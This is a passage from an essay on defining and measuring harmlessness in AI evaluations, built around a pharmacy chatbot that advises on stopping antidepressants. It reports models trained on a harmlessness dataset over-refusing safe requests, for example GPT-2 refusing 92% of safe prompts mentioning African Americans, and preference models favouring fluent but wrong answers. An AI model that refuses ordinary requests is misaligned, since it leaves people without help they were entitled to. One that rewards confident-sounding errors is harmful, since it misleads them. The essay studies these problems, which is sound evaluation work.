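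It can't follow customers for months, so it chooses four defects in an answer that make withdrawal more likely. The table applies these to the tapering answer, to an answer that tells the woman to stop tonight but lists the symptoms to expect and gives a doctor's number, and to an empty reply.

| Defect | Tapering answer | "Stop tonight" | Empty reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends stopping at once | 0 | 1 | 0 |
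| Does not mention lowering the dose gradually | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Names no withdrawal symptoms | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Does not send her to a doctor or pharmacist | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The empty reply got a perfect score when "harmless" meant "free of dangerous content", and it no longer does. But its total now makes it more harmful than an instruction to stop tonight. Most pharmacists would probably disagree, since a customer who gets no reply may well ask somebody else. If a recommendation to stop at once counts for five, the totals become 1, 6 and 3.

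Wallach and colleagues call this structural validity, which concerns whether the indicators are combined in a way that fits how they relate to the concept. Their own sum for demeaning text is open to the same objection, because a call to treat disabled people like animals adds one to the total, and so does a remark that they are like furniture. Evaluators can reduce the problem by reporting each part of a composite target separately, as Bean and colleagues recommend. A reader could then see that one answer told the woman to quit and another told her nothing.

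The pharmacy still has to write guidelines and decide, for instance, whether "over a week or so" counts as gradual. It also has to choose which customers' questions to include. When it shows its list of defects to a psychiatrist, she may notice that none of them concerns the return of the depression, which could be worse than withdrawal. The pharmacy can then add a defect or limit its claim to withdrawal.

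If it limits the claim, it can report that two pharmacists found none of the four defects in 93% of answers to a sample of customers' questions about stopping antidepressants. This is clumsier than "93% harmless", but readers know what they would have to dispute. The definition does not settle whether the four defects reflect a single underlying quality. Researchers have examined that statistical question in a psychometric audit of the safety benchmark HarmBench.

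### How many benchmarks define their target

Complaints about missing definitions predate today's chatbots. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett and others audited four benchmarks for stereotyping and found that they often lacked a clear account of what they measured. The four included StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, whose crowdworkers had only a loose definition of "stereotype". Both compare the probability a language model assigns to a sentence that expresses a stereotype with the probability it assigns to one that does not. Wallach and colleagues think the designers of both benchmarks went straight from a general definition to the instruments, without a systematised concept in between.

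Tests of mathematical reasoning have a similar gap, even though their answers are right or wrong. Wallach and colleagues note that the designers of MATH say they target problem-solving abilities, while the designers of FrontierMath refer to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. A model could be good at solving the problems it is given but contribute nothing to research.

Bean and colleagues tried to measure how common such gaps are. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and the language model GPT-4o mini then cut them to 522 by screening titles and abstracts. On 50 papers that people had also sorted, the model kept eight of the nine relevant papers and two irrelevant ones. A team of 29 experts read the 522 papers and kept 445. One expert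 answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, and a second sorted the answers into simpler categories for counting.

The reviewers judged that 52.2% of the definitions they found were widely agreed. Since only 78.2% of the papers included a definition, about 41% of the benchmarks (0.782 × 0.522 ≈ 0.41) include a widely agreed one. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite the review to support their claim that poor validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless" and misleading.

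The share of benchmarks that meet the standard of Wallach and colleagues could be higher or lower than 41%. The reviewers judged whether the target itself had a widely agreed definition, not how the paper treated it. A paper that defined "harmless" with great care would still have been placed in the contested group, because people disagree about harmlessness. But the 78.2% includes papers with any explicit definition, and a general one like StereoSet's falls well short of a systematised concept.

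The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Two of them independently coded each paper in a random sample of 46, and Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with the formula

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where P is the share of papers on which both gave the same answer and k is the number of possible answers. Perfect agreement gives 1, and picking answers at random with equal chances gives 0 on average. The mean over 30 questions was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues call moderate. On whether the paper explicitly defined its target, however, the reviewers agreed only 53.7% of the time. With two possible answers that makes κ = 2 × 0.537 − 1, or about 0.07. On whether the definition was contested, κ was 0.32.

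The 41% is based on these two questions. If both reviewers had answered "yes, defined" at random 78% of the time, they would have agreed on about 66% of the papers, more than they actually did. The shortfall could be chance because the sample is so small, but 78.2% and 41% are still rough estimates at best. They are also weak evidence about harmlessness in particular, since only 8.1% of the benchmarks, about 36, concerned alignment. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

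A supporter of definitions could argue that the reviewers disagreed because "explicitly defined" was itself vague. They had to judge whether the paper explicitly defined its target, and experts could reasonably differ on how much explanation counts as an explicit definition. Bean and colleagues accept that their less consistent questions show where their own definitions could improve. Yet the same reviewers agreed on 95% of the papers about whether the task looked like a plausible way to measure the target, even though "plausible" is also imprecise. They may have agreed so often because nearly every task looked plausible.

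### How much definition is enough

An undefined word makes a score indeterminate only when its different meanings would lead to different results. If one chatbot tells every customer to stop taking their medication tonight and another explains tapering and sends everyone to a pharmacist, the second is less harmful by any sensible definition. A pharmacy that only has to choose between the two can leave "harmless" undefined.

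A supporter of definitions would reply that the pharmacy knows this only because it has checked that the possible readings agree, so it has used several definitions rather than none. This is a good reply when the two chatbots are close. The refusing model in the earlier example gave fewer dangerous instructions than its rival but left more women in withdrawal, and nobody could have noticed the conflict without separating the two meanings. When one of the chatbots is plainly terrible, asking for a written definition first seems excessive.

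The definition also need not be complete. Where people cannot agree on what a target is, Bean and colleagues suggest saying what it is not, for example that "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning". A similar rule that a refusal does not count as a harmless answer would have put the refusing model below its rival without a definition of harm. No definition could be complete, because the words in it also have borderline cases. It only has to be precise enough that raters apply those words in the same way, which a pilot study can show. Evaluators must still decide how much evidence of validity they need. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive answer, though they want more evidence when the stakes are high.

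The argument also does not require the definition to come first in time, only to be fixed by the time anyone relies on the score. Wallach and colleagues expect evaluators to revise it when the instruments turn out to be too costly or impractical, although raters who change their criteria during grading would take revision much further. The danger is that a pharmacy whose favourite chatbot fails could remove the defect responsible from its definition and accurately report the score under the new one. It can guard against this by settling the definition before it scores a fresh set of answers.

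The argument is weaker when applied to readers, who may keep using their own meaning of a word after evaluators publish a definition. Suppose a developer defines "harmless" as "contains no slurs" and announces that its chatbot is 99.9% harmless. The announcement is misleading even though the definition is precise and public. Adcock, looking back on his work with Collier, still holds that researchers should justify definitions by the goals and context of the research rather than treat them as true or false, and accept that others with different goals will choose differently. By that standard, the developer's definition is unjustified if the goal is to protect customers, but a pharmacy and a regulator could still publish quite different scores under the same name.

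Many people who use scores don't see the definitions behind them. Branford and Kraft mention journalists, regulators and managers choosing a model. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) report in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks an important role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A careful definition in an appendix doesn't help an official who sees only "harmlessness: 93%". Evaluators could help by naming the score after what they counted, for example "answers free of four withdrawal defects", though companies may prefer a shorter name for marketing.

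Evaluators must also decide whose meaning to fix. Adcock discusses an objection by the political scientist Frederic Schaffer, who calls it one-sided to favour the meanings that matter to researchers over those that matter to the people they study. The woman in the antidepressant example might regard another year of exhaustion as the main harm, yet it is not among the pharmacy's four defects. Adcock responds mainly by arguing that Schaffer's account of his opponents is one-sided too, which does not answer the objection. Wallach and colleagues offer a better reply by proposing that users and other affected people help choose the definition. That would allow exhaustion to be considered, but somebody would still have to decide how it compares with withdrawal.

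Finally, a precise definition can define the wrong thing. The patterns for demeaning text leave out slurs and can match text that demeans nobody. For example, the nickname of England's women's football team, the Lionesses, equates a group of women with an animal. A chatbot that helps a woman write about a boss who called her a cow will probably repeat the insult. Wallach and colleagues warn that people who use such measurements to suppress demeaning text may censor outputs like the chatbot's.

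Wallach and colleagues don't claim otherwise for their method. In the 2024 paper they say that it is "not a panacea" and will often expose the shortcomings of an evaluation. The evaluators can add slurs to the list and put the Lionesses among the counterexamples. But the colleague who noticed the missing slurs already knew that slurs are demeaning, and she used that knowledge to judge the definition.

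## The view that judges need no definition

If the colleague could see that slurs are demeaning before anyone had written it down, her judgement might have served as the measure from the start. Bai and colleagues relied on this kind of judgement when they trained an early Anthropic assistant. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people's intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". For example, most people who read two replies to the woman on antidepressants could say which one they would rather a friend received, but few could write down the rule behind their choice.

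### How Anthropic and OpenAI guided their raters in 2022

Anthropic's crowdworkers repeatedly picked one of two responses, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. Conversations got worse on the harmlessness task, where workers picked the more harmful response, and tended to improve on the helpfulness task, where they picked the more helpful and honest one. Workers also recorded how strong each preference was. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and used the rest to train a preference model, a program that predicts which of two responses people will prefer.

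Bai and colleagues looked at the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They didn't check the workers' choices when selecting them, but conjectured that people who write well also judge well. They later compared the workers' choices with their own on about 320 pairs and found about 63% agreement, which they called poor. That is a κ of 0.26 on the scale Bean and colleagues used for their reviewers.

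The workers had some guidance, so this was only partly a case of judging without definitions. Their instructions compared a helpful assistant to a friend or an expert. In one example, about a user who wanted to introduce a new dog to her cat, the researchers praised a reply that gave correct advice and suggested a vet if serious problems arose, and faulted one that made up statistics. The researchers also discussed difficult cases with their regular workers in a chat channel, where they suggested treating confident inaccuracy as harmful. The workers therefore learned from examples and hints, much as people learn most words, but nobody told them where to draw the line between harmless and harmful.

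OpenAI gave raters much more written guidance for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes the instructions for the final evaluations. These define a harmless output as one that does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage to property, the environment or important institutions, and give examples such as not giving bad real-world advice. Raters should prefer a much more helpful output that is only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the stakes are high, as in medical advice. A reply about antidepressants therefore can't make up for extra risk by being more helpful.

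Even these instructions leave some decisions to the raters' judgement. In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. The final instruction is to use their best judgement.

Ouyang and colleagues chose their labellers partly by how well they agreed with the researchers, with a loose cutoff of 75%. The labellers then agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The difference between this and Anthropic's 63% is not good evidence that the written definitions improved agreement, because Anthropic's figure measures agreement between workers and researchers, and the tasks were different. Screening doesn't explain the higher agreement either, because a second group of labellers who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time.

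Developers now write far longer accounts of what they want. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models. Anthropic declined to define "helpful" in 2022, but the constitution explains the word at length, without turning the explanation into a scoring rule. It says that helpfulness means caring about people's deep interests and intentions, rather than pleasing them or naively following instructions. Anthropic still generally favours good judgement over strict rules, and compares Claude to a senior professional who doesn't need a checklist. A rule such as "always recommend professional help" on emotional topics would apply even when that is not in the user's interest. Anthropic accepts that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate, and keeps firm rules for cases such as help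 with bioweapons.

### Using a word correctly without a definition

Wittgenstein gave the best-known philosophical defence of undefined words in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He argued that board games, card games, ball games and a child throwing a ball at a wall share no single feature, only overlapping similarities, like the build, eyes and walk that members of a family share in various combinations. People learn the word "game" from examples and use it well without a definition. The word "helpful" seems similar. A correct sum, a kind word after a funeral and a blunt warning about a rash investment all help, but they have little else in common.

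He also denied that a word needs exact boundaries. "Stand roughly there" is a good instruction if the person ends up in a suitable place, and adding a distance in centimetres might not improve it. People can draw a sharp boundary around "game" for a special purpose, but they don't need one to use the word. People can also know things they can't put into words. Someone may know how a clarinet sounds but be unable to describe it, although someone who claims to know the height of Mont Blanc but can't state it sounds confused.

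Raters who are given a definition still have to judge how to apply its words. However carefully the pharmacy's guidelines explain "gradual", at some point a pharmacist must decide without further guidance whether a reply fits. If her unaided judgement is good enough at that point, a defender of the view that judges need no definition can ask why it wasn't good enough for "harmless".

A supporter of definitions can accept all this and still want one. Two pharmacists are more likely to agree on whether a reply mentions a doctor than on whether it is harmless, so it makes sense to have them judge the easier question unaided. Scoring a chatbot before selling it to the public may also be the sort of special purpose for which Wittgenstein allowed sharp boundaries. His argument shows that people can share a concept without a definition, but not that a particular group of raters shares this one.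 Evaluators can check whether the raters agree.

### Creativity and school essays

In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the consensual assessment technique, which uses agreement between judges to measure creativity. Researchers had long argued over what makes a product creative, and Cseh and Jeffries, in *A scattered CAT*, describe the technique as avoiding this dispute by taking no side on the criteria. Experts independently rate a set of products, such as poems, by comparing them with one another, and nobody tells them what creativity is. A poem counts as creative to the extent that suitable judges independently agree that it is. The judges need not know why it is creative, as Jeffries (2012) explains in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*.

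Judging without a definition often works. In one large trial, 13 experts rated 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems written by American eighth-graders for many different assignments. The experts' scores agreed very closely, even though the pieces were much less alike than those in earlier trials.

Some of the reliability of such panels comes from averaging. If r is the typical correlation between two judges' scores and k is the number of judges, the reliability of their average score is

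R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Suppose the scores of any two judges correlate at only 0.3, so the judges disagree a lot. The average score of 13 such judges would still have a reliability of about 0.85, which means that a second panel of the same kind can give nearly the same average scores.

Some schools and exam researchers grade essays in a similar way. In comparative judgement, teachers read two essays at a time and decide which is better, without a rubric, and a statistical model turns many teachers' decisions into a scale. With a few dozen comparisons per essay, the resulting order is usually very reliable. Comparing is easier than assigning a mark, and it cancels out differences in severity, since a harsh marker and a lenient one may still prefer the same essay. The same reasoning supports Anthropic's use of pairs.

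Anthropic collected each choice only from the person having the conversation, so it could not average several people's judgements of the same responses. But a preference model trained on tens of thousands of choices can learn their common patterns and ignore some individual mistakes. Bai and colleagues found that their largest preference model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did. The model had learned only from choices like the workers', so pooling their judgements seems to have improved on a typical single judgement. This is probably the study's best evidence for relying on intuition.

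The method depends on having the right judges. When 10 experts and 106 non-experts rated the creativity of 205 poems, the non-experts' ratings were inconsistent and did not match the experts'. A little instruction can also help good judges agree. *A CAT with caveats* describes a trial in which 16 professional graphic designers rated 60 artworks. Agreement was acceptable among designers given no such instruction, but higher among those told to discount technical execution.

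Harmlessness also differs from creativity, much as it differs from the acceptability that linguists ask speakers about, because judges who all agree about it can still be wrong. Under Amabile's definition, a poem is creative if suitable judges agree that it is. But a reply that makes customers ill is harmful even if every pharmacist who reviewed it approved it.

Raters who see only the text may lack the facts they need. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI at first asked their labellers to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but dropped this intuitive judgement because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. A toxic sentence, for example, is bad in a customer's chat window but may be useful for training a toxicity filter. The team switched to narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class or contained violent content.

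### What Anthropic's workers took "harmless" to mean

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the dataset that Anthropic released. They couldn't ask the workers what "harmful" had meant to them, so they looked at what the workers had typed to provoke the model. Most prompts concerned something racist, violent or illegal. Other main topics included privacy, drugs, sexual content and pranks. The dataset gives all of these prompts equal weight, whether the worker asked about bestiality or violent crime, talked about farts, or asked the model what it would write with alphabet soup.

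Chehbouni and colleagues then read about 4,200 of the responses that workers had judged the less harmful of a pair, and sorted them into three groups.

| Response judged less harmful | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, repetition, or a failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful: answers the provocation or insults a group | 43.7% |

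A model trained on the winning responses as examples of harmlessness would learn mostly from failures and harmful text. Chehbouni and colleagues tested the effect on three older models with little or no safety training. OPT refused about 1% of unsafe requests when they trained it only on the helpfulness data, and 63% when they added the harmlessness data. But its refusal rate for safe requests also rose, from 0.1% to 26%. GPT-2 ended up refusing 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people.

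These results count against the dataset, but less clearly against judging harm without a definition. Workers only picked the less harmful of two responses, so a worker shown two harmful ones may have picked correctly. The mistake was to treat the less harmful response as harmless. A "both are unacceptable" button would have prevented much of this without requiring anyone to define harm. The uneven refusals don't obviously come from the missing definition either. Workers who try to provoke racist replies will mention ethnic groups under any definition that covers racism, and a model may learn to treat the names of those groups as a warning sign.

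The variety of the prompts is also weaker evidence of confusion than it looks. Bai and colleagues wanted varied data and encouraged workers to find new ways to make the model misbehave. Two workers could have the same idea of harm while one tests it with burglary and the other with slurs. To show that they understood the word differently, someone would have to give them the same pair of responses and see whether they chose differently. Still, a question about alphabet soup hardly fits any ordinary sense of "harmful", so at least a few workers seem to have had an odd idea of the word or little interest in the task.

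The audit's own criterion for acceptability is too narrow if taken literally. Chehbouni and colleagues counted a response as acceptable only if the model declined to go along with the provocation, which would exclude a harmless answer about alphabet soup. They also classified the responses themselves and read each conversation only once, so nobody knows how far a second reader would have agreed with the 11.8% figure.

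### Errors that raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested what people attend to when they judge freely, which an audit of one dataset can't show. Crowdworkers judged news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by models. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked the same outputs for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition, irrelevance and refusal.

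Hosking and colleagues then calculated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did inconsistency, where the output misrepresented information in the request. A product description that gets the battery life wrong could therefore score better than a polite refusal to write one. Less than 1% of the outputs in the sample were harmful, so the experiment can't measure how much weight people give to harm.

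They also told models to write either assertively or hesitantly, and compared the crowdworkers' error counts with their own careful checks of 300 examples. The crowdworkers missed many errors, especially when the wording was assertive. Hesitant answers contained fewer factual errors than normal ones, partly because they made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), though this might be partly because better answers also sounded more confident.

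Anthropic's preference model made similar mistakes. In a few comparisons it was confidently wrong, and each time the better reply was an admission of ignorance while the worse one was polished but misleading. In the worst case, it strongly favoured a fluent explanation of American presidential elections, which gave the wrong number of electors, over an admission of not knowing how they work. Bai and colleagues point out that researchers had written the fluent reply by hand, so it may have been unlike anything in the training data. But they also noticed that their workers often preferred replies with broken web links, even though the detailed instructions warned that the model invented links.

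This is a serious weakness for the woman on antidepressants. A crowdworker who doesn't know about withdrawal may well prefer "Halve the dose for a week and then stop, you'll be fine" to a reply that the right speed depends on the drug, because the first sounds more competent.

A defender of intuitive judgement can reply that only competent people were ever claimed to recognise a good answer, and that crowdworkers aren't competent judges of facts they haven't checked. A pharmacist would see the problem with halving the dose. This reply is fair, and it also means that a definition would not have been enough. Hosking and colleagues gave their second group of raters a description of each error, and assertive wording still misled them. These raters also reported more factual errors in replies written for a different question, although they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request.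 Apparently their low opinion of the whole reply affected how they judged its facts.

But the reply depends on who counts as competent. Anthropic picked people who wrote well, and OpenAI picked people who agreed with its researchers. Neither method would reliably find people who know about drug withdrawal, and OpenAI's makes the panel reflect its researchers' own idea of a good answer. Evaluators can use professional qualifications to choose judges of medical advice, because pharmacists have to pass exams and their mistakes eventually come to light, but deciding who is qualified to judge a joke about religion is much harder.

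### What a preference score can support

At a minimum, a preference score supports the claim that these raters, given these prompts and pairs, preferred one model's outputs to another's. Ouyang and colleagues found some evidence that such preferences extend to other raters. The second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The researchers also split their labellers into five groups and trained models on the choices of four. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the four groups used in training. One set of raters' preferences is therefore a fairly good guide to those of similar people given similar prompts.

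Raters' preferences are less informative if they depend on how the feedback is collected. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compares feedback from people who scored each response separately with feedback from people who ranked two responses side by side. In about 60% of cases, the two formats could yield contradictory preferences. Ties seem to account for part of this, since the formats agreed more often than not when one response had a clearly higher score. Even so, a developer who reports that raters preferred its model should also report how it collected their preferences.

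None of this shows that the preferred model is harmless. Raters may have preferred it for its confidence, and both models may be unacceptable. A pharmacy that wants to avoid writing a definition would do better to follow the MYCIN experiment and ask suitable experts whether they accept each answer. It could then report, for example, that nine out of ten pharmacists would be willing to give the chatbot's answers to a customer. Readers would understand this without a definition of harm, and many would find it more useful than a count of four defects.

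When the pharmacists split five to five, they may disagree about how quickly people can safely stop taking the drug, which further research could settle. They may instead disagree about whether another year of exhaustion is worse than a month of withdrawal, which research could not settle. If the pharmacy recorded only their votes, it can't tell which disagreement caused the split.

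## The view that criteria emerge from judging

To find out why its pharmacists disagreed, the pharmacy would have to ask them. Suppose one of them rejected an answer because it suggested St John's wort, a herbal remedy that can interact dangerously with many antidepressants. That fault isn't one of the pharmacy's four defects. She would have objected to the suggestion a week earlier if anyone had asked, but nobody thought to ask until a chatbot made it. Some researchers think criteria usually arise this way, so evaluators should expect to write them and apply them at the same time.

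### Grading tweets

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check a language model's outputs automatically. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several possible checks for each criterion, either short programs or instructions for a judge model. Meanwhile, the developer grades sample outputs with a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those grades.

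Nine practitioners tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. In their task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they found out what those criteria were by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this a "catch-22" and the resulting change in criteria "criteria drift".

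Criteria drifted in two ways. Five participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them required the extracted items to be proper nouns, and at first failed any output containing an item that wasn't one. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

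Adding a criterion seems harmless when it covers a real fault, such as the advice about St John's wort. Relaxing "all" to "most" is more worrying, because the participants may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. They may instead have realised that "all" was stricter than they needed, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

One participant twice failed outputs they thought were acceptable, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. This made the grades more reliable but less valid.

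Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people judge outputs. That is a strong claim to base on nine people who spent less than an hour on the task. Most of them had not chosen the task, and they had probably never considered what counts as a well-known entity in a tweet. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model would produce different outputs. They compare this to courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases arrive.

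### Criteria written before and after seeing answers

Experts might start with firmer criteria than lay people. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, studied five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Each participant read a request to a chatbot, such as one for weight-loss advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three models' answers and revised their criteria or added new ones. Five language models went through the same two stages.

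The experts knew a lot about what they wanted before they saw any answers. Dietitians set limits on added sugar and targets for fibre, and worked out acceptable calorie deficits. But after reading the answers, the experts and lay people wrote or revised about as many criteria as they had written at the start. Some of these were responses to mistakes, as when a dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended both. In others, they endorsed what the answers already did, such as putting foods in a bulleted list.

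Dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before reading the answers, but an average of 4.2 afterwards. Criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6, though the later figure counts only new and revised criteria, so the dietitians may have kept the old ones. Still, reading the answers seems to have drawn their attention to presentation.

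Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is criteria drift or overfitting, where a machine-learning model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. They leave the question open, and their experiment could not have settled it, because everyone in a field saw the same three answers to each request. The experiment also had no group that wrote criteria twice without seeing answers, so some additions may reflect only more time to think.

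A follow-up could give two groups of dietitians different answers, then ask each group whether it accepts the criteria that the other added. A group that hadn't added the rule against carb cycling would probably accept it, because a dietitian can recognise the danger without having seen the answer that prompted the rule, but it might not accept the bulleted list as a criterion.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any outputs, then return to look for errors and omissions if there is money for it. They did not test whether this produces better scores.

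### Learning criteria from experts' comments

Experts often comment on drafts without writing a rubric. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, tried to recover the criteria behind such comments. A language model reads comments on marked passages and writes a rubric. It uses the rubric to predict the experts' comments on those passages, and revises the rubric where the predictions are wrong. After ten rounds, the researchers keep the version that did best on a second set of documents and test it on a third.

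Across nine tasks, a judge model gave the predicted comments an average of 2.90 out of 10 when the predicting model had no rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the refined one. For research proposals, refinement expanded the rubric from five items to nine. One of the new items covered literature reviews that list papers without comparing them.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear that criteria emerge from judging. In seven of the nine tasks, a language model had written the "expert" comments from an existing rubric, so the criteria existed before the comments. In the two tasks with comments from real reviewers, the refined rubric raised the score from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. The gain for proposals is smaller than the typical variation between runs without a rubric. The comments on proposals also came from a single reviewer,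 so even a perfect rubric would have included that person's habits.

### How thermometers improved

Needing criteria to judge answers and judgements to find the criteria may seem circular. The philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists dealt with a similar circle. NYU's lecture notes, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, quote Edmond Halley's complaint in 1693 that each workman marked thermometers by his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". A common scale needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature, such as water boiling. But without a thermometer, nobody could show that water always boils at the same temperature.

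Scientists used the boiling point anyway. Using thermometers calibrated to it, they found that the temperature of boiling water varied with the vessel and the air dissolved in the water. They then switched to the steam above the water, whose temperature was steadier.

Even thermometers that agreed at both fixed points disagreed in between. NYU's notes on the next chapter give these readings for three liquids:

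| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Scientists would already have to know the temperature to find out which liquid expands evenly as it warms. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided this problem by checking whether thermometers of the same type gave matching readings. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while the readings of air thermometers matched much more closely, so he preferred air.

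Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast, which interviewed him, describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it. For temperature, the starting point was touch. People trusted early instruments because they mostly agreed with what felt hot or cold, and later trusted them over touch.

A pharmacist's sense of harm could play the role of touch, and the list of defects the role of the thermometer. She accepts the list because it mostly matches her judgement, though neither has to be right at the start. By using the list, she may then find that she tends to pass confident answers that leave out warnings, and an answer about St John's wort may show her a gap in the list.

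The comparison has limits. NYU's *Study Questions for Chang (2004) Inventing Temperature* asks why Chang thinks this approach explains progress rather than justification. A list of defects may be better after five revisions and still not be good enough. Regnault's test also relied on agreement, and pharmacists who learned from the same textbook can agree on the same mistake. Following up with customers who stopped their medication could expose such a mistake, but it would not settle how exhaustion compares with withdrawal.

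### Validity as an argument for a particular use

How good the criteria have to be depends on what the pharmacy wants to do with the score. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, gives an account of validity from educational testing on which evaluators validate a proposed interpretation and use of a score, rather than the test itself. They set out the steps from the observed performance to the conclusion, then check whether each step is plausible. For the pharmacy, the steps might be:

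1. The pharmacists' marks correctly record the defects in the sampled answers.
2. The sampled answers are typical of those that customers will get.
3. Customers who get answers with fewer defects are less likely to go through withdrawal.
4. The remaining risk is low enough to put the chatbot on the website.

Suppose a trial shows that customers read only the first two sentences of an answer. An answer that mentions withdrawal symptoms in its last paragraph would have none of the listed defects, but it would not protect those customers. The pharmacy should then require the warning near the top, a requirement it could hardly have worked out from the meaning of "harmless". If the pharmacy only wants to decide which answers a pharmacist should double-check, the old criterion may be good enough.

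Kane's approach therefore suits criteria that develop with use, but the criteria must eventually be defined, because Kane counts an interpretation as valid only if it is well defined. The view that definitions must come first also allows revision until somebody relies on the score, so the two views differ mainly on whether to start with a definition or a set of answers.

In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that validity theory combines two concerns, support for what a score means and support for using it. The pharmacy could show that its score predicts withdrawal and still be wrong to launch the chatbot, for instance if customers who would have phoned a pharmacist asked the chatbot instead.

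### Fitting the criteria to a favoured model

A pharmacy that has already paid for a chatbot cares how it scores and may be tempted to drop from its criteria any defect the chatbot has, whereas scientists who compared thermometers had little reason to care which of two cups of water was hotter.

Suppose it has paid for model A and scores 100 answers each from A and a rival, B.

| Defect | Model A | Model B |
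|---|---|---|
| Recommends stopping at once | 2 | 2 |
| Does not mention lowering the dose gradually | 5 | 6 |
| Names no withdrawal symptoms | 40 | 8 |
| Does not send the customer to a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | 24 |
| Total | 50 | 40 |

B has fewer defects. The pharmacy then decides that a list of symptoms might frighten customers into noticing symptoms they would otherwise have ignored, and drops the criterion requiring one. A now has 10 defects and B has 32. The reason is not absurd, and the person who proposed it may sincerely believe it, but she probably would not have thought of it if A, rather than B, had listed symptoms.

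*EvoLM* (2026) describes a training method that deliberately fits criteria to preferences. It rewards a model for writing any criterion that widens the gap between the scores of preferred and dispreferred answers. The criteria became more specific, which makes them easier for a judge model to apply, but they aren't independent evidence that the preferred answers are better.

### Revise, freeze, score again

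The usual reply is to develop the criteria separately from the final scoring. The pharmacy revises its list on one sample of answers, freezes the list, and scores a fresh sample. It also regrades any earlier answers whose scores it wants to keep.

**Revising on one sample.** The pharmacists can change the list as often as they like while they read, say, 60 answers. They should see varied questions. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) recommends showing people diverse tasks so that their criteria don't become too specific. Even a varied sample can miss rare faults. If one answer in 100 suggests St John's wort, there is about a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) that none of the 60 does.

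Once the list is fixed, the pharmacy can't drop a criterion because the model it prefers failed the final test. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), by Rauh, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind, similarly suggests refining the definition of a harm while building a benchmark, so that the benchmark either matches the definition or differs from it intentionally.

People can change how they apply a criterion even when its wording stays the same. A pharmacist who has read many reckless answers may start to accept "over a week or so" as gradual. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) compares two rounds of human ratings of research ideas and corrects for such changes by including the same control ideas in both. The pharmacy could likewise mix twenty old answers, unmarked, into each new batch. A further problem with judge models is that they reversed their verdicts less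 than a third of the time when researchers reversed the criterion in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026).

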